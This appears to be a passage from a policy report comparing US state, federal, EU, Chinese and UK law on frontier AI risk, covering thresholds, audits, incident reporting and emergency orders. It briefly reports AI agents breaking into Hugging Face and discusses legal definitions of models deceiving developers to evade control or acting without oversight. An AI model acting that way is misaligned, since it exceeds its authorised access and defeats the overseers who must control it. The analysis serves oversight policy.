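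California's vetoed SB 1047 used a lower damage threshold than the laws that followed. New York's RAISE Act originally set its casualty threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), before the legislature changed it to match California's.

| Law or bill | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
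| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, not counting falls in share value |

A cyberattack that did $700 million in damage to a power grid and injured nobody would have met SB 1047's threshold but would not meet any of the later ones. The choice between 50 and 100 casualties probably matters less, because nobody can predict the casualties from a hypothetical attack that precisely.

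### Reading the FRONTIER Act's definition

The U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July 2026 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. Most of this wording matches the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Neither text defines the key phrases, so regulators and courts would have to interpret them.

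A risk would probably count as "foreseeable" if a competent developer should have expected it. If a company's own testers warned that a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon, the company could hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. A company that ran no tests might argue this, but a court could ask what proper tests would have found.

"Material" is harder to apply because the bill doesn't specify a probability. The risk of a mass-casualty attack is surely material at one in ten and surely not at one in a billion. Developers usually say they cannot rule out a biological danger, which doesn't show where the risk falls in that range.

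A model can "materially contribute" to an attack without being its main cause. Suppose a trained microbiologist is planning an attack and one of the model's answers fixes a failed experiment. The contribution looks material if the attacker had been stuck for a year, but it is small if a colleague would have spotted the problem the next day. The case would depend on evidence of uplift, and there is very little of it for skilled users.

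The words "a single incident" suit a rare disaster better than a steady rise in ordinary crime, so they could exclude the kind of harm that AI already causes. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate extortion attacks that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. If one self-spreading program did the same damage to the same 10,000 companies, a court would probably call it a single incident.

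The meaning of "property" could also decide a cyber case. If an attack destroyed $400 million of a company's data and equipment and cut its market value by $3 billion, the FRONTIER Act would count only the $400 million. California's definition covers "tangible or intangible property" and doesn't mention shares, so a lawyer there could argue for counting the $3 billion too.

SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill also differ on which incidents a developer must report. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the federal bill. Under SB 53, it could argue that it had no duty to report unless the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a greatly increased risk.

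### Help that is already public

The FRONTIER Act's test for a model's help with a weapon is whether that help is publicly available, while California's test is whether it is "expert-level". If a model coaches a beginner through a difficult procedure that a published paper describes in full, the coaching may well be expert-level, but under the federal bill the developer could argue that the help is publicly available because anyone can read the paper. The government would answer that the model, unlike the paper, can examine the beginner's failed attempt and explain what went wrong. Much of the dispute in a biological case could be over whether tailored advice is "publicly available" when the facts behind it are.

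The separate exclusion for public information doesn't let a developer cite a rival's chatbot, but the FRONTIER Act's phrase about assistance has no such limit. If a rival released a free model that gave the same coaching, a developer could argue that the coaching was publicly available. A court would probably read the two provisions together and reject the argument, but Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

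OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. This fixed baseline keeps a new model from looking safer merely because earlier models have spread the same knowledge.

In computing, the exception could cover a model that explains a well-known flaw, but it should not cover an agent that carries out an attack using that flaw, because the agent does work for the attacker that no public document does. The bill also leaves "cyber weapon" undefined. Attackers already use software built for legitimate security testing, so a developer could dispute whether its model had helped to make a weapon.

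### What counts as a dangerous capability

President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 came closer than the current state laws to defining dangerous abilities directly. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered large models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons
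- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws
- evading human control through deception.

Under the order, a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This suits a law about testing, since users may remove or get around safeguards. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act focus instead on the risk from a developer's activities. Good safeguards can reduce that risk, which gives developers a reason to build better ones.

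The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It generally expects signatories to set their own measurable capability levels for each risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already written their own definitions of dangerous capabilities. The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 wording and Anthropic's CB-1 wording from April 2026, both of which Anterola and colleagues reproduce. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026.

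| Company level | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without people | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
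| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish | None |

The two companies' lower levels for biology are similar. Anthropic once said in its policy that it had not yet worked out an exact threshold for cyber, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released.

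Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 to show why formal thresholds matter. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview was at least as capable on the same simulated network, but Anthropic had set no such threshold for it to cross. Anthropic still restricted access as a precaution, but without a threshold, outsiders had no written commitment against which to judge that decision.

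### Developers set the levels and can move them

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" for dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act also refers to the thresholds a developer uses, although a federal official would set minimum requirements for the plans that contain them. Relying on developers' thresholds makes sense while the science is young, since a legislature could easily write a test that becomes useless within a year, but it also lets a company choose the standard it will be judged by under the law.

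Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published safety plans against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, and the researchers assessed the companies' written plans rather than their conduct. But vague plans are also hard to violate, which matters in California because a developer there can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own plan. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

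A company can change the level at which it treats a capability as dangerous, as Anthropic did with its CB-2 threshold. In April 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that many models already gave such teams significant help with novel weapons in the literal sense, and said the wording did not match the risk it had in mind. It revised the threshold on 26 May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists, and Anthropic called the change a clarification.

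About two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, a report on the company's tests, placed the more powerful Mythos 5 below CB-2. It called this decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That statement would have been hard to reconcile with placing the model below the April threshold.

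If many models already met the old wording, it was probably too broad to be useful. But when a company loosens its threshold shortly before a difficult decision, outsiders have good reason to want someone else to set it. SB 53 would not prevent such a change, but it requires a developer that materially changes its plan to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders can review a classification but may struggle to repeat the tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic relied on labor-intensive evaluations when it later found that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for this threshold since May.

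### What a classification triggers

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. The legal analysis of Opus 5 would also apply to its September successor, Claude Opus 5.5, if that model has the same classification. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber.

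Under SB 53, neither classification stops a release. Whatever level a model reaches, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases the model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The classification matters because the developer must follow its own plan. OpenAI's April 2025 plan required strong safeguards during a Critical model's development and before its release. If that commitment still applied and OpenAI ignored it, California could seek a penalty.

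The company levels also don't match the legal definition. CB-2 concerns disasters worse than a pandemic, so a model far below that level could still help someone injure more than 50 people. In Astra's case, the Critical level includes attacks that a model carries out when given a general goal, which California law might treat as conduct without meaningful human oversight. But it also includes finding flaws for a human attacker to use, which SB 53's weapons clause leaves out.

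Under the EU code, a signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. For Opus 5, Anthropic would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for a CB-1 model. The code also normally calls for at least one level that the model has not reached, and CB-2 can serve as that level for Opus 5. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so it would probably need to define one for Astra or justify another way of judging the risk.

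**Under the FRONTIER Act**, both companies would probably count as very large developers, which have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If new capabilities invalidated the verifier's earlier approval, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days. It would have to refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days, and later issue renewable 90-day orders.

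The word "imminent" suggests that an attack must be close, but the bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so a secretary could argue that Astra presented one as soon as it was available, even without evidence of a plot. Congress should say whether it intends this broader reading, which would give the secretary power over many more models.

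### Expected harm as a common measure

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing misuse risks by their expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a certain type of company, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If vetting customers prevented 90% of this misuse, the model would add $12.5 million. A regulator could compare models, and ways of releasing them, by the expected harm they add.

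In the paper's worked example, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime costs of about $500 billion. To reduce the added harm to $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut criminals' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

Anterola and colleagues describe these figures as illustrative and based much of the input on their own judgement. Their $500 billion estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the values for AI's effect. They leave out AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defenders' AI is most advanced. Without those crimes, the added harm would still be about $18 billion.

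They argue that the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the exact figure, since $68 billion is so far above $1 billion. That is somewhat reassuring, but the formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If three inputs were each four times too high, the result would be 64 times too high. The comparison with $1 billion is also inexact, because the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes, while the laws refer to a single incident.

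Their proposed minimum threshold for cyber is based on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, rather than on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the attack under fixed conditions. To guard against a lucky result, the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate would have to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success is always enough. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would cross the threshold in about 10% of ten-attempt tests but 63% of hundred-attempt tests. They rightly insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, but a minimum success rate would be a better safeguard against luck.

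For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set such a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record to check estimates against. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people. A model that raises the yearly chance of that attack by one in 10,000 adds one expected death a year, while a model that raises it by one in 100 adds 100. Experts could defend either estimate of the increase, and no existing data would show which was right.

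Anthropic's trials with experts show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small and that Anthropic published no margin of error, so the result could easily have been above 2.

Expected harm is still useful in biology for showing where people disagree. Two experts may agree on how much damage an attack would do and disagree only about whether a beginner could manage the laboratory work, which researchers can test. But expected harm would be a poor basis for a fine or a ban, because each side could choose the probability of an attack that suited its case.

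### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless make a similar calculation a legal standard. At least every six months, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states a similar aim but is voluntary.

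A verifier who applied the test literally could approve a very dangerous model. Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and could help someone kill 10,000 people. If officials value each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $100 billion, so the benefits would outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of an attack was below 50%. Few people would accept even a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths because a model was useful to businesses, especially since the victims might gain nothing from it.

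The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so a useful enough model could pass even if its developer had refused a cheap safeguard. In this example, if the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, a $10 million filter that halved it would save an expected $500 million a year. The model passes without the filter, even though the developer should plainly add it.

The verifier's forecasts of both benefits and harms would be uncertain. A developer can show current sales, but the value of a future medical discovery is speculative, and the chance of a biological attack is even more so. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but catastrophes are rare, so a bad forecast might never be discovered. If a catastrophe did happen, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

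A verifier could still do useful work under this standard without a reliable probability of catastrophe. It could test whether filters stop dangerous requests, check whether a developer had ignored its own testers, and reject an unsupported benefit estimate.

A more workable standard would depend on whether any further safeguard would reduce the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and would set a maximum level of risk that no benefit could justify. The bill lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, so the department could require verifiers to examine both issues. But Congress would have to change the definition before a developer could fail on those grounds alone.

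## What have the states, the European Union and China enacted?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. None of these laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce the most serious risks as well as disclose them, and the European Commission can demand that they withdraw a model. China has no statute on frontier models and relies on its laws on biology, computer networks and online services.

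### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety plan, publish it and comply with it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the plan. They include how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. For example, a company must describe how it "approaches" the use of outside testers, but saying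 that it rarely uses them might be enough.

With each new model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and report how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep that information for five years.

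Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
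- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which applies only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident and failing to follow the company's own plan. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for not reporting them, a gap that New York and Illinois copied.

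All three laws exclude losses in share value from property damage. SB 53 does this in a separate section, so a lawyer could not use its broad definition of property to count such losses.

The attorney general may never learn of a violation unless an insider reports it. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

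### New York's late changes

New York first enacted a tougher law than the one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original text, in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required a large developer to implement a written safety protocol before releasing a model and prohibited any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

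*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026. This version repealed the original text and replaced it with one based on SB 53. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's final law is still stricter than California's on reporting. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished. California allows 15 days from the date of discovery, which may differ from the date when New York's 72 hours begin.

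A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the scheme's running costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The scheme registers companies without approving their models.

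The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme and lets it issue rules. That power could matter more than the difference in deadlines, because the office could make vague duties more specific without new legislation.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and it passed with broad bipartisan support, according to the Daily Herald. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a safety plan begins a year later.

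The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an independent audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York law. The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

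The company must give the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read the material on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state receives the same redacted copy, so officials may be unable to check the most sensitive findings.

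The audit mainly tests whether the company has substantially complied with the law's planning and disclosure duties. A company could therefore pass by following a weak plan or fail by falling short of an ambitious one. But an auditor who looks at internal records can catch a company that promises a safeguard and never builds it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
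| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the safety plan and audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
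| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Illinois also allows its emergency management agency to charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

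All three laws let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

### California's laws for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 has the same agency set up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from selling or carrying out the audits the bill covers. The deadlines are 1 January 2028 for SB 813 and 1 January 2029 for AB 1405 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

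These two laws regulate auditors of AI models. CIO Dive describes the register as setting standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. LaCasse does not mention any duty for developers to hire an auditor, and neither law requires a way to shut a model down, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California State Assembly, defined an audit to include either a check against state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The assessment could be more valuable, because it could show that a model is unsafe even when its developer has followed its own plan. Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California has to open its register, so the first auditors in Illinois may have to work without the register.

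### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold. It must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

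The duty to mitigate is the main difference from the American laws. A developer that found a serious danger, described it accurately and did nothing about it would break the European act, but it would break California's SB 53 only if its own plan had promised to do something. The European duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

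The act describes the duties in general terms, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, explains them in detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. When the code came out, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time it releases the model. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

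The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with about 26 minutes' revenue for California's maximum penalty for one violation.

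As of December 2026, the Commission was not known to have fined anyone under these powers, and a fine that soon would have been surprising. The Commission can also request information without announcing it, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has been inactive. No penalty under SB 53 was known either.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's Biosecurity Law has been in force since April 2021 and applies to anyone who works with dangerous biological materials. It bans biological weapons, requires approval for riskier biotechnology research and regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It contains no duties specific to AI models, so it applies more clearly to someone who uses a model's advice in a laboratory than to the company that supplied the model.

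China's Cybersecurity Law, which is also binding, bans hacking and the supply of tools made for it, and requires network operators to secure their systems. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but sets no test or deadline for developers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

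China's government has more direct control over public chatbots. Under binding rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, officials can use this process to delay a launch. The rules mainly concern a service's output, including content that endangers national security, and they don't cover a model that a company only uses internally.

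The AI Safety Governance Framework is the Chinese measure closest to the American and European approach to frontier models. Its second version, published in September 2025, addresses the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons, as well as the loss of control over AI. The framework is technical guidance, and a company can't be fined merely for ignoring it. But regulators may draw on such guidance when they assess a service, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

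The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. Using AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack is still a crime under older laws.

Other countries have similar gaps. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used public information up to August 2026 to assess 24 countries. Most had done relatively well at setting up institutions but were weaker on testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

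### A dangerous result before release

Suppose that in February 2028, with these laws unchanged, a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it could materially help someone develop a biological weapon. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody has been hurt.

In the three American states, the company would probably not have to report the finding to anyone straight away. The 15-day, 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, and the finding isn't one because no harm has occurred and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

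The states might learn of the finding later, from the summary of internal risks that the company normally sends them every three months or from the risk summary it publishes if it releases the model. The Illinois auditor might also discover it, and a safety employee in California or Illinois could report it to the attorney general if it showed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

None of the three laws gives an official the power to stop the release. An attorney general could seek a penalty if the release violated the company's plan, but that would be difficult to show if the plan is vague. The federal government used export controls, not a law on frontier AI, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

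**In the European Union**, the company would have to reduce the risk. If it had signed the code, it would also have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before going ahead and send its report to the AI Office by the time of release. The Commission could then demand that the company improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. But the Commission might learn of the danger only on the day of release, and its powers are better suited to a model on the market than to one still in a laboratory.

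China has no deadline specifically for the company to report the test result, but officials could delay a public chatbot built on the model if the result came up in the security assessment. In the United Kingdom, no frontier AI law would require the company to tell anyone, and AISI could not stop the release.

If a thief copied the model's weights before release, a signatory to the European code would have five days to report the breach. Under the three state laws, the theft would become a critical safety incident only once it led to death or injury. By then the thief could have shared the model widely, and a warning would be much less useful.

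### Do the laws require disclosure more than safety?

Critics make a strong case that the state laws require companies to describe their safety measures but don't require those measures to be effective. California's legislature partly conceded this in SB 53, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

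The laws may discourage ambitious promises. A company that pledges to delay any model above a certain risk level can be penalized for breaking that pledge, while a rival that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" faces a much lower risk of penalty.

The usual argument for disclosure is that it makes later rules and enforcement possible. Employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare a company's conduct with its published plan. Lawmakers can use incident reports to see which failures are common and require specific safeguards. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

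Illinois offers some support for this reply. Within ten months of the signing of California's SB 53, Illinois copied its disclosure duties and added an outside check on them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. But Illinois did not act on lessons from California's incident reports, because the first public summary of them is not due until January 2027. California's law gave Illinois a useful text to copy and improve, but had not yet given it better evidence.

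The summaries may also reveal little, because they must be anonymous and only a handful of companies will be reporting. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Some secrecy is sensible for a report about a weapons risk, but it will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a state is acting on what it receives.

The larger problem is that the laws mostly require reports after someone has been hurt, which is too late for disclosure to help prevent a disaster. States could fix much of this by requiring large developers to tell them confidentially, within a few days, when a model crosses one of the company's own danger thresholds or when someone steals the model's weights. This would add little to companies' burden, since they already run the tests. Officials would still need the power to act on a warning, but a record of warnings would make it easier to argue for that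 power.

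## What has Washington proposed, and what has it done without a statute?

Members of Congress have proposed powers to test frontier models before release, audit their developers, suspend a model in an emergency and shut one down. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these. In June, without any of these powers, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new models and used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models away from the public.

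The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors have to start again.

| Power | Bill | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 29 September 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Testing before release | American AI Security Act | 10 November 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Committee and House Intelligence Committee |
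| Audits and emergency orders | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| Shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 23 July 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Incident reporting | AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | No vote reported |
| Liability | AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | By November 2026 | No vote reported |

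### Testing before release

No state law lets an official stop a dangerous model before its release. Two federal bills would come closer by requiring the government to test models first.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part before putting any system above a compute threshold on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

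The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review covered AI models, and substantially modified versions of them, before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could take 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

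That timetable suits cyber tests much better than biological ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range took about 15 hours, so the NSA could repeat such a test many times in a month. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices took its participants eight weeks, after more than a year of preparation. A 60-day review of biological risk would therefore have to rely on faster but less informative methods, such as benchmarks and expert red-teaming. The NSA also specialises in signals intelligence and network security, so it would need to borrow biologists, whereas the Energy Department already runs national laboratories that do some work on biological threats.

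If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but an understaffed agency would let models through unreviewed. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't fill the gap because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He has a point about clearances, but capacity is a problem for the government too, and Congress would have to pay to expand it.

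Neither bill appears to deal with accidents before release. A review that begins when a company is ready to launch a model would come too late to prevent the model from escaping during testing.

A less demanding bill, Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department designate models by their capabilities and require developers to report dangerous findings within seven days. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists a capability that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure among the reportable findings, along with chemical and biological threats. The bill would therefore cover a dangerous test result before release, which the state laws' reporting deadlines do not. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours.

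### The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one of them, the Republican Erin Houchin, citing the incident as the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

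Officials would learn more from the bill's audits than from those in Illinois. A licensed verifier would send its assessment of a very large developer to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the plan is enough. Federal officials could read the unredacted report on request. They could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

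The emergency power is the bill's most forceful part. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it would work as follows:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier's referral may prompt this, but the secretary can act without one. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security, who has no veto.
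2. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice, a hearing of its side and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger is too close for that.
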